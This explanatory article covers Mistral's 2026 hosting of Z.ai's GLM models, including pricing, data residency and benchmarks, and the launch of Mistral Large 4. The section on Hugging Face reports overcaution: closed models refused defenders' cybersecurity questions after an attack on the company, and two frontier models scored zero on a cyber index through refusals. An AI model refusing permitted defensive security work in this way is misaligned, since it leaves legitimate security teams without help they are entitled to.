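# Mistral's hosting of Z.ai's GLM models in 2026 and the launch of Mistral Large 4

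## Mistral and Z.ai before August 2026

Mistral AI, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, both build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced that it would sell access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own platform. The news drew attention because Mistral appeals to customers largely because it is European, and because it had not released a new large general-purpose model of its own since the spring. Mistral opened a public preview of its next such model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October.

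### Open weights, tokens and hosting

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Its developer sets them through training, which repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can download the model and run it within the terms of its licence.

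Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Hosting means running a model on one's own servers and selling access to it. A company can host a model that another company trained. If the weights are open, the host may need only the download and a licence that permits commercial use from the developer.

Models read and write in tokens, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told French lawmakers at a hearing that a token is a few letters of a word, a digit, a few pixels of an image or a very short sound (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). For one Mistral model, he said, a developer pays €1 per million tokens sent to the model and €3 per million it generates.

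Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. An early example is Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023. Burton and Maini (2025) explain in *Mistral AI* that it has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, so it runs at the speed and cost of a 13-billion-parameter model. The design reduces computation, but whoever runs the model still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Most companies may therefore need a host to run a very large open-weight model, even if it is free to download.

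### The two companies

Mensch founded Mistral in Paris on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two had worked in Meta's AI division. They started with about fifteen people, most of them researchers. Mensch told the lawmakers that they aimed to counter an oligopoly they had seen forming from inside the big American companies. They planned from the start to release open models as a way for a small newcomer to unsettle established firms. They released the first, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under a licence that allows almost any use.

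In September 2025, according to Burton and Maini, most of Mistral's openly licensed models were its smaller ones, and businesses had to pay for a commercial licence to use the larger ones.

In a December 2023 interview that Burton and Maini quote, Mensch described Mistral's mission as creating "a European champion with a global vocation". By January 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling the company "the great European hope" against the American giants, based on a €600 million funding round that valued it at almost €6 billion.

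Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is based in Beijing and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* points out that the company has been on an American blacklist since January 2025. The blacklist is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, and exporting American technology to the foreign organisations on it requires a licence.

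Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. *Le timing est cruel* (Baba Aissa, 2026) described it as a free model that customers could run themselves and that came close to the best American models at coding. Mistral had no connection with it at that point. Mistral's platform ran only its own models until August, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*.

### Mensch before the National Assembly

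On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependencies. He said Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. About 75% of its sales were in Europe, including about 30% in France. It was also spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

Much of the hearing concerned how a company like Mistral covers its costs. Mistral sells software for running AI agents, along with applications that it develops with large customers. It also hosts models and charges for the tokens. Mensch said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity for hosting costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and that a competent operator can earn about $20 billion a year from it. That leaves a gross margin of around 50%, which helps pay for training new models.

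Mistral was far from the scale these figures assume. The sites Mensch listed included a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and a planned 80-megawatt site in France. He gave 2029 as the target for a full gigawatt and called even that insufficient. Three months later, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gave the later date of 2030 for up to one gigawatt.

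The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reported Mensch's most repeated remark, that Europe had "two years" to build its own AI before it became permanently dependent. His claim to the committee was narrower. He said that France had surplus electricity, that American companies could afford to buy it up before the demand for AI had fully arrived, and that he expected them to do so within two years. He argued that Europe therefore had to invest hundreds of billions immediately, because in two years it would be too late. His deadline was for securing power and data centres, not for catching up in model quality.

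He was less absolute about sovereignty than his reputation suggests. Asked about Europe's strengths, he said it obviously could not compete without depending on outside suppliers. He wanted lawmakers to think about leverage instead of isolation, arguing that a continent that makes and exports some of its own digital services has something to bargain with. But he also warned that without a European alternative, Europeans would have to import their models and would then depend on choices and biases from elsewhere, "the United States and China in particular". What Mistral did in August is compatible with his rejection of isolation but harder to reconcile with his warning about imported biases.

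Mensch called Mistral one of the leaders in open models and said it was training its next generation of models in France, on the country's largest computing cluster. He also said Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding them, but he gave no test results. Within five weeks, in a June post that The Next Web quoted, he wrote, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," though he added that Mistral had steadily narrowed the gap.

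### What Mistral released between April and October

When Mensch testified, Mistral's newest general-purpose model was Mistral Medium 3.5, released two weeks earlier. Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates its release, with open weights, to 28 April. Mistral Small 4, also a general-purpose model, had come out on 16 March. The next general-purpose model of Mistral's own in the changelog after Medium 3.5 is Mistral Large 4, on 6 October.

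It would be wrong, though, to say that Mistral shipped no new model after May. It shipped several, all of them specialised:

- OCR 4, which turns scanned documents into structured text, on 23 June, and its update OCR 4.1 on 16 July
- Leanstral 1.5, which writes formal mathematical proofs that a computer can check, on 30 June
- Robostral Navigate, which steers robots using a single camera, on 8 July
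- Shieldstral, a small model that screens content for safety, on 4 August

The last two are missing from the changelog but appear in Mistral's company blog feed. Mistral released no new general-purpose model between 28 April and 6 October 2026.

Mistral's sources give different dates for the start of the gap. The changelog dates Medium 3.5 to 28 April, but in the blog feed, Mistral AI (2026) dates the post introducing it to 22 May. The changelog's date is more reliable. *Mistral Medium 3.5* (Mistral AI, 2026), the model's documentation page, also gives 28 April, and its version number, 26.04, also indicates April. The feed dates another post thirteen minutes before the one on Medium 3.5, so Mistral most likely republished older posts that afternoon.

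The gap lasted 161 days, the longest between general-purpose models in the changelog, which goes back to January 2024. The next longest was the 112 days between Medium 3.1 in August 2025 and Large 3 that December, and Mistral updated its Magistral reasoning models during that time. Large 3 and Large 4 were ten months apart, but that count leaves out Medium 3.5, which Mistral described as "frontier-class" and sold as its model for coding and agents. Z.ai released both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, during the 161-day gap.

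When Large 4 appeared, Lellouche (2026) wrote in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* that Mistral's detractors had been saying for "long months" that Chinese open models and the American giants had outdistanced it. He was describing a general mood, but The Next Web had made a more specific comparison in June. It observed that Mistral trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in capability, users and valuation, with Mistral last valued at about €11.7 billion and Anthropic at roughly $965 billion. It argued that being a supplier no foreign government could switch off solved a problem of control but didn't improve quality.

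### "Le Chaton Fat"

The most widely shared comment on Mistral's position was a joke about an invented model. On 28 May the company replaced its chatbot, Le Chat, with an AI agent called Vibe. Users hated losing the old name, and some of them invented a forthcoming model called "Le Chaton Fat" (the fat kitten) on Mistral's Reddit forum. Lellouche (2026), in *Le Chaton Fat*, reported that it was among the most discussed subjects on X, in France and abroad, by the weekend of 13 and 14 June, and explained to readers that the model did not exist.

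People posted fake benchmark charts in which the giant cat model beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and a mock EU notice banning it as "too heavy to regulate". Its supposed specifications included a speed of 1,000 meows per second. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, joked that corporate clients would soon ask him about it. Mensch joined in, replying that the correct name was "le gros chaton".

The episode is better understood as a running joke that spread beyond its original audience than as a deception, since anyone who read as far as the speed, measured in meows, was unlikely to be fooled. Some later accounts do treat it as a deception. In October, L'Internaute's *Le Chonk* (2026) called it an "infox", the French word for fake news. The timing helped the joke spread. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most capable models, and Anthropic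 had withdrawn them worldwide. The Next Web thought the joke caught on because many people really wanted a powerful European model that nobody could revoke, though Mistral had none to offer that week.

Mensch used the attention to announce, in a series of posts, a new open-weight model for the summer, with early access in July. *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) covered the posts on 17 June. Later that day, Baba Aissa published his article on GLM-5.2, an existing Chinese open-weight model. Mistral did not publicly release its promised model in July or August. The first new large open-weight model announced for its platform that summer was Z.ai's, on 11 August.

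### Timeline from May 2026

- 12 May: Mensch testifies before the National Assembly's committee of inquiry.
- 28 May: Mistral launches Vibe in place of Le Chat.
- 13–14 June: the "Chaton Fat" joke spreads on X.
- Mid-June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- 17 June: the press reports Mensch's promise of a new open-weight model for the summer.
- 11 August: Mistral announces that it will host GLM-5.2.
- 28 September: Mistral makes GLM-5.3 generally available on its platform.
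- 6 October: Mistral opens the public preview of Mistral Large 4.
- 22 October: Mistral adds GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller Z.ai model.
- 29 October: Mistral publishes the weights of Large 4, as reported by Lausson (2026), in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*.
- 31 October: the date Mistral set for retiring GLM-5.2 in favour of GLM-5.3, and for steering new users of Medium 3.5 to Large 4.
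- 23 November: Z.ai releases GLM-5.4, while the larger GLM-5.5 slips from November to early 2027, according to Le Fil IA's *Après le blocage d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic, un développeur chinois d'IA se tourne* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article in The Decoder that draws on Reuters reporting.

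## How Mistral serves and prices GLM

The announcement that Mistral AI published on 11 August 2026 was mostly about infrastructure, with only a few sentences on GLM-5.2. Mistral was making its regional endpoints generally available, opening a preview of a more expensive service level called the Priority Tier, and asking large companies to commit in advance to computing capacity in Europe. It also wrote that its platform would support open models from other developers, "starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2", and that these would run on "the same infrastructure, regional controls, and service commitments" as Mistral's own models.

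Mistral serves GLM on the servers it already used to run its own models for customers. Customers can keep inference in Europe or the United States by using regional endpoints, which are web addresses tied to each region. Service commitments come with the Priority Tier, so customers on the standard service get no uptime commitment for GLM or for Mistral's own models.

Mistral also wrote that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centres or cloud environments. Those customers could also run GLM-5.2 themselves, so the new service mainly suited customers who wanted someone else to run the model or who needed extra capacity.

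### From request to answer

To have GLM-5.3 fix a bug, for example, a developer's program sends the code and instructions to Mistral's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The request must include the model's name, "zai-glm-5-3", and a key that identifies the developer's organisation. A developer who already uses one of Mistral's own models may only have to change the name.

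Developers also choose where to send each request. Mistral's *Regional inference* documentation page lists global, European and American endpoints. The global endpoint is the default, and Mistral does not commit to processing its requests in any particular location. The European endpoint covers several data centres in the EU and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), so it may not satisfy an organisation whose rules require processing inside the EU. Each regional endpoint serves only the models that Mistral hosts in that region, so developers have to check that the model they want is available there.

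Mistral's servers then load Z.ai's published weights into memory and generate the answer token by token. Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), describes it as served "without Mistral modifications", which means that Mistral adds no training of its own. The context window is 1 million tokens, and an answer can be up to 128,000 tokens long. Mistral returns the answer through the same endpoint, with a count of the tokens it will bill.

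A coding agent needs to open files and run tests as well as write text. On regional endpoints, Mistral supports this only through function calling. The model's answer names a function and its inputs, and the developer's program runs the function and sends the result back in a new request. An agent that runs on the developer's machine can therefore use the European endpoint. It can't use Mistral's Agents service there, nor Files, which stores uploaded documents, nor Batch, which runs non-urgent jobs at a 50% discount. Mistral's regional guarantees do not apply to any workload that depends on an unsupported feature.

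### What reaches Z.ai

None of these steps requires contact with Z.ai, since a host that has downloaded the weights can run the model without sending anything back to its developer. Mistral manages the chips on which the model runs. Under its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the contract for handling customers' personal data, Mistral processes the data on the customer's behalf with the help of subcontractors. The addendum does not mention Z.ai. On this evidence, customers' prompts and the model's answers do not go to Z.ai.

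This conclusion is based on how the service works, and Mistral does not explicitly promise it in the announcement, the model's page or the addendum. Z.ai's absence from the addendum is also weak evidence on its own, because the addendum took effect on 12 March, five months before the GLM service began, and does not name sub-processors, which are listed in Mistral's online Trust Center. A customer who needs certainty would have to check that list or get a written assurance.

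Scaleway, a French cloud company that also hosts GLM-5.2, tells customers more directly that their data never leaves its servers and that no telemetry (automatic usage reports) goes to the model's provider. The technical arrangement is much the same at both companies, so Mistral could presumably say the same about Z.ai.

Mistral may train its own models on users' inputs and outputs in the free mode of Studio, its developer platform. The addendum lets customers opt out of training, and Mistral opts some products out by default. But clicking "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in an app gives Mistral permission to train on the rated exchange.

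### What can leave the region

A customer who pays for the European endpoint controls where inference happens, but some other data may still leave the region. In the announcement, Mistral AI allowed for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors outside the chosen region. According to Mistral's help page *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?*, such transfers are temporary and depend on the feature in use. Under the addendum, Mistral may send personal data to any country whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, or to other countries with legal safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses.

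Mistral warns that its systems outside the region may handle account settings, API keys, billing, access management, usage analytics and other operational records. These records should not include the text of prompts, but they could show that a company used a particular model heavily on a given day.

The list of sub-processors and the places where they work can change. *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (Schneider, 2025) documented that in February 2025 Mistral, which had used Google's cloud for personal data only in Ireland, added the United States. Mistral had promised to notify customers of any change to the list, but the same revision limited that promise to the addition or replacement of a sub-processor. Mistral no longer had to notify customers when an existing sub-processor, such as Google, began handling data in more places. In the 2026 addendum, the automatic email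 still covers only additions and replacements. Customers have ten days to object to a new sub-processor on data-protection grounds, and if the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected product.

Customers also have limited ways to check where their requests were processed. Mistral advises them to log the endpoint address, model name, time and request identifier. This log proves where the customer sent a request, but the customer has to trust Mistral about where it was processed. The addendum entitles customers to ask for supporting documents. If those aren't enough, a customer may pay for one on-site audit a year, with 90 days' notice and an independent auditor chosen by both sides.

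### How long Mistral keeps the text

How long Mistral keeps text depends on a setting separate from regional inference, which determines where a model runs. Mistral's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, normally allows the company to keep API inputs and outputs for thirty days to monitor abuse.

A customer can ask Mistral not to retain their data. Under the terms in Mistral's *Zero data retention*, the company then keeps inputs and outputs only for as long as it needs to generate the answer. The customer has to apply and give a legitimate reason, and Mistral may refuse. With zero data retention on, Mistral also stops monitoring the customer's API use for abuse.

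The setting covers only requests that Mistral can answer without storing anything for later, so it again excludes Agents, Batch and Files. It also excludes experimental models and those in public preview. GLM-5.3 therefore qualified once Mistral made it generally available on 28 September. Mistral Large 4 entered public preview on 6 October and did not qualify while the preview lasted. For at least a few weeks, a customer with strict retention rules could use Z.ai's model on Mistral's platform under better privacy terms than those for Mistral's own flagship.

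### List prices

Mistral charges the same list price for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4: $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.14 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Cached tokens are input that Mistral's servers have already processed, so the servers can reuse the earlier work, and Mistral passes on part of the saving. A coding agent, for example, sends many requests that usually begin with the same instructions and files.

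An early French version of Mistral's *Pricing* page listed GLM-5.2's cached input at $0.26. A later English version listed it at $0.14, exactly a tenth of the price of fresh input. The table compares these prices with those of a smaller GLM model and two of Mistral's own.

| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, early listing | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
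| GLM-5.2 (later), GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | – | $7.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $0.50 | – | $1.50 |

GLM cost slightly less than Medium 3.5 for input and about 40% less for output, but nearly three times as much as the older Large 3.

A coding task that uses 200,000 fresh input tokens, 800,000 cached ones and 50,000 output tokens over a series of requests would cost about $0.61. The fresh input costs $0.28, the cached input $0.11 and the output $0.22, so output accounts for more than a third of the cost despite being less than 5% of the tokens. Without caching, the task would cost $1.62.

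Regional endpoints add 10% to every part of the bill, including cached tokens, so the task costs about $0.67 on the European endpoint. Some hosts charge more for service that doesn't include a regional guarantee. Modular's *GLM 5.3*, a rival host's product page, lists fresh input and output at Mistral's standard rates but cached input at $0.26, which brings the task to about $0.71. For a task with no cached tokens, Modular's list price matches Mistral's standard rate and is lower than its European rate.

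### The Priority Tier

The Priority Tier costs 75% more than the list price. According to Mistral's *Priority Tier*, Mistral handles these requests before standard ones when its servers are busy and commits to 99.5% uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

To use the priority tier, customers have to contact Mistral, describe the traffic they expect and agree limits for each model, such as a maximum number of requests or tokens per minute. They then ask for priority in each request their software sends. If a request exceeds the limits, or if Mistral has no priority capacity left for that model in that region, it normally falls back to the standard service. Mistral reports in the response which tier handled the request. Companies that rely on the priority tier have reason to track how often their requests fall back, because the standard service has no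 uptime commitment.

Mistral applies the surcharge after the discount for cached tokens, so they still cost less than uncached ones. The example task costs about $1.07 with priority on the global endpoint.

The cost of priority on the European endpoint is less clear. Mistral defines both surcharges as multiples of the standard list price but gives no rule for combining them in its billing terms for the two services. The customer would pay 1.925 times the list price (about $1.18 for the example task) if Mistral multiplies them, or 1.85 times ($1.13) if it adds them. But Mistral's *Pricing* page describes a package called Enterprise APIs at 75% above list, which includes regional data controls, an uptime commitment and higher rate limits. On that description, the customer would not pay a further 10%.

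| Example task | Multiple of list price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, global endpoint | 1 | $0.61 |
| Standard, European endpoint | 1.1 | $0.67 |
| Priority Tier, global endpoint | 1.75 | $1.07 |
| Priority Tier, European endpoint | 1.75 to 1.925 | $1.07 to $1.18 |

The lower figure fits the wording on the price page better. Customers have to negotiate access to the tier anyway, so they can settle in their contract which figure applies.

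### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.4

Mistral made GLM-5.3 generally available on 28 September. The next day it deprecated GLM-5.2, its first GLM model, seven weeks after announcing it. A deprecated model still works, but its host advises against building anything new on it and usually sets a date for switching it off. Mistral gave customers until 31 October to move to GLM-5.3 at the same price. Anyone who had tuned a product to GLM-5.2 and wanted to keep using it could still run the weights elsewhere, which would be impossible with a closed model that its developer had withdrawn.

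Z.ai says in its documentation for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvements come from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions should therefore cost about the same to run, which fits with the unchanged price.

On 22 October Mistral added GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and accepts images as well as text. The example task costs about $0.08 with this model. Z.ai had released it eight weeks earlier, on 26 August, according to Z.ai's release log, *New Released* (2026). Mistral had taken about as long to add GLM-5.2.

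GLM-5.4 followed on 2 December. It accepts images and uses what Z.ai calls a Loop Transformer design. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and GLM-5.4 runs 28 of those layers twice, which adds computation for each token without adding parameters. Each token should therefore cost more to produce than with GLM-5.3, but Mistral kept the list price the same.

The post announcing GLM-5.4 wrongly gives the model 750 billion "active" parameters. That number is the total, since *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) calls it a 750-billion-parameter model. The post also lists only European regional endpoints as available. If the usual 10% surcharge applies to them, customers pay $1.54 for fresh input and $4.84 for output, and the example task costs $0.67.

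Mistral advertised GLM-5.4 as available "on day zero", which normally means from the day a product is released. Z.ai had announced the model nine days earlier, on 23 November, so Mistral must have been counting from some other event. Willison (2026) tried the model on the day of the announcement and reported in *GLM-5.4* that only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use it, through Z.ai's own service. Z.ai had not yet published the weights and planned to do so after "necessary safety hardening".

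Mistral's "day zero" therefore most likely means the day Z.ai published the weights, since Mistral describes the outside models on its platform as open-weight. Mistral's post does not define the phrase, which could instead mean the first day Z.ai allowed other companies to serve the model. Either way, developers who wanted GLM-5.4 during those nine days had to send their prompts to Z.ai.

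## Why customers wanted GLM-5.2

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June 2026. It published the weights on 16 June, according to NVIDIA's model catalogue. By the time Mistral announced its service eight weeks later, developers had had time to try GLM-5.2, and events in June had given European companies a reason to want a model that no government could switch off.

### The model and its size

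GLM-5.2 reads and writes only text, and Z.ai built it mainly for long programming jobs. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.2*, suggests giving the model a whole codebase and asking it to reorganise one part without changing what the software does, or giving it a research paper and asking it to reproduce the experiments. Such jobs require the model to keep many files, test results and earlier decisions in view, which is why Z.ai stresses its one-million-token context window.

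Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters, while its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion, with 40 billion active. The FP8 version stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. That is far more than one AI chip holds, so most companies would need a host.

Two changes since GLM-5.1 make GLM-5.2 cheaper for whoever runs it. When the model generates a token, a component called an indexer picks out the earlier tokens that are likely to matter, and the model compares the new token only with those. GLM-5.2 uses the same indexer for four layers at a time, which by Z.ai's figures cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context window is full. The model also has an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead, and the rest of the model then checks the predictions together. Z.ai reports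 that the runs of correct predictions are up to 20% longer than before.

### What the MIT licence allows

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the licensed material. The main condition is that they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text.

Mistral needed no contract with Z.ai to offer GLM-5.2. The model's licence lets a host run the weights on its own servers and charge customers per token. Businesses owe Z.ai no royalties, as ProPakistani noted when the model came out, and the licence has no regional restrictions. A host could also train the model further and sell the result under another name.

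The licence does not oblige Z.ai to fix faults, support hosts or publish its next model on the same terms. It also disclaims any warranty, so if the model causes damage, the host and its customers have to settle who pays.

### How good it was at release

Z.ai published many test scores with GLM-5.2, and the press most often quoted those from two coding tests. In SWE-bench Pro, a model receives a real codebase with a bug to fix or a feature to add, and automated tests check whether its changes work. GLM-5.2 scored 62.1, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model works at a computer's command line on jobs such as compiling software or configuring a server. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0, a few points below GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

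Z.ai itself ran both tests on GLM-5.2. It wrote a tailored prompt for SWE-bench Pro, and it is unclear from the model card whether GPT-5.5 was tested under the same conditions. The 3.5-point lead is small enough for such choices to matter. Z.ai also ran Terminal-Bench with GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, with no time limit. The score rose to 82.7, above the 78.9 that Z.ai listed for Opus 4.8 in its comparison of the best reported set-ups.

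Outside organisations ran three of the other coding tests, so those results deserve more trust.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Who tested GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 85 | 84 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 58 | 70 | Z.ai |
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Proximal |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 | PostTrainBench |
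| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | Abundant AI |

GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on all three outside tests, but only narrowly on two. It won clearly on the third, PostTrainBench, which measures how well an agent can improve small models by training them further. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 on all six tests. The gap was widest on SWE-Marathon, which The Decoder described as a set of very long tasks such as building a compiler. GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8 there, although Z.ai was promoting it for this kind of work. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, it was 24 points behind GPT-5.5, so the much-quoted win on SWE-bench Pro was a favourable comparison.

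The testing firm Artificial Analysis reached a similar verdict. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on its index, which combines many tests, according to noze's *GLM 5.2*. That made it the highest-scoring open-weight model and fourth overall, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60, Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55.

The software developer Simon Willison also rated GLM-5.2 highly in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), but he called its drawing of a possum on an e-scooter "just bad". He compared it with one by its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which had drawn a recognisable animated possum. Both models produced their drawings by writing code.

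GLM-5.2 did not lead for long. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) called China's latest breakthrough. Then Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three days after Mistral's announcement. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai measured a coding gain of about 50% over GLM-5.2 on an in-house test. By October Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mistral's customers got GLM-5.2 just as it stopped being Z.ai's best model, and they waited more than six weeks for its replacement.

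### Price and the figures for Chinese models

Price was the most common reason for choosing a Chinese model. Reuters reported in early July that GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much to run as comparable American models, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. The difference matters most with agents, which may send dozens of requests to finish one task. Fortune (2026) quoted a July Goldman Sachs report that linked the growing use of agents to demand for cheaper models. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to find sales leads, told Fortune he estimated that more than 90% of users didn't need Anthropic's best models and wanted "something good enough".

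MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* argues that Chinese companies are selling cheap tokens to win market share around the world, and that Europe could quickly come to depend on their models. But the developer of an open-weight model can't easily raise the price later, because other hosts can keep selling the same model for less.

By September, LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s'affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) was reporting that Chinese models handled more than half of the tokens consumed worldwide. It also reported that these models had won over French sovereign AI providers and influenced Mistral's strategy. The article's introduction gives the global share without defining what it counts.

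The figure most likely comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. Similar OpenRouter figures were circulating that summer. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cited a Bloomberg estimate that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens US companies used there. GuruFocus estimated 63% for the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

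OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to worldwide model use. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and companies that buy models straight from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud provider. Developers who use a marketplace are also more likely to shop around on price. Token counts also give free models a lot of weight. For example, Tencent's free Hy3 came first in a weekly ranking that Lingua Sinica published in July, with 8.25 trillion tokens.

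The same ranking is better evidence about GLM-5.2 itself, because it shows that many developers who could choose among models on the same site chose GLM-5.2, even though some alternatives were free. Developers ran 3.14 trillion tokens through it that week, compared with 2.2 trillion through Claude Opus 4.8. Only four models, all Chinese, had more traffic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

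The US government's order to Anthropic in June covered two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government lifted it at the start of July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while the order was still recent news. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found the Saturday release unusual and thought Z.ai was taking advantage of both the order and AI researchers' anger at Anthropic over hidden safeguards that affected their work.

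The order showed that the US government could cut off foreign customers' access to an American model soon after its launch, though few European companies lost much. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to vetted organisations, so for most customers the order affected only Fable 5, which had just launched. GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute for Fable 5, scoring nine points lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

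In late June Jürgen Seitz, a professor at Offenburg University, argued in the German magazine Focus+ that Europe should use open Chinese models as a stopgap while it developed its own. He wanted them run on European servers because he considered Chinese servers uncontrollable. Mistral began selling something close to this six weeks later. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan that included contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government cut off access to a model.

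The Chinese government might also restrict access. Reuters reported in July that the government had invited AI companies, including Z.ai, to meetings about possible limits on overseas use of their models. Such limits could stop Z.ai from publishing its next model, but they could not remove GLM-5.2 from a server in France, which is the main protection open weights offer.

Mistral added GLM-5.2 more than a month after Anthropic's customers regained access. The suspension therefore better explains why companies wanted a fallback than why they would use GLM every day.

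### Hugging Face and the security questions

Hugging Face runs the website where Z.ai and many other developers publish their models. After an attack on the company, its staff wanted an AI model to help analyse the attackers' first traces. Closed models resisted answering the cybersecurity questions, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article by the French outlet Next.

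Makers of closed models cannot easily avoid this problem. A defender who asks what a piece of malicious code does may send much the same words as an attacker who wants to improve it, and the company serving the model has little way of telling them apart. A security team can run an open-weight model itself and set its own rules. The refusals continued into the autumn, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored zero on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index because they refused the tasks. Mistral made fewer refusals a selling point of Large 4.

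Attackers benefit too. According to Lingua Sinica, Forbes quoted researchers who judged GLM-5.2 "good enough" for offensive hacking at a fraction of the cost of Mythos. The incident is stronger evidence of demand for the model than for a hosted service, because a team that buys access from a host has to follow the host's rules on use and might not want to send evidence of a break-in to another company.

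### The gap in European hosting

In June a Reddit user found sixteen companies serving GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, including Z.ai itself and American providers such as Cloudflare, Together and Fireworks, but none from Europe. AI-Radar wrote about the post and concluded that a European company with sensitive data had to either send the data outside the EU or buy hardware and run the model itself.

That is slightly overstated, since a host doesn't have to sell through OpenRouter. Scaleway's GLM-5.2 service, for instance, was not on the list. A company's servers may also be outside its home country. But a developer comparing hosts on OpenRouter, the usual place to do so, would have found no European one, and AI-Radar was right to see an opening for European cloud companies.

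Z.ai had trouble keeping up with demand. According to three people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip As Demand for its GLM Model Soars*, the company was considering designing its own chip because surging use and US export controls were making computing power scarce. Even customers who had no concerns about sending data to China therefore had a reason to look for another host.

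### Lacroix's explanation

In its August announcement, Mistral gave a general explanation, writing that customers valued open models because they could inspect them, adapt them and keep what they built with them. It presented GLM-5.2 as an extension of that openness "beyond our own models".

Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, was blunter. Le Recul quoted him in French on 25 August as saying that GLM-5.2 was an excellent model that everyone loved, that it was open-weight, and that there was no good reason to do without it. Le Recul did not say where he made the remark. The most likely source is his interview with the American outlet VentureBeat about the announcement, which French Tech Journal also quoted. If so, he probably spoke English and the French is a translation, but only the timing and subject link the remark to that interview.

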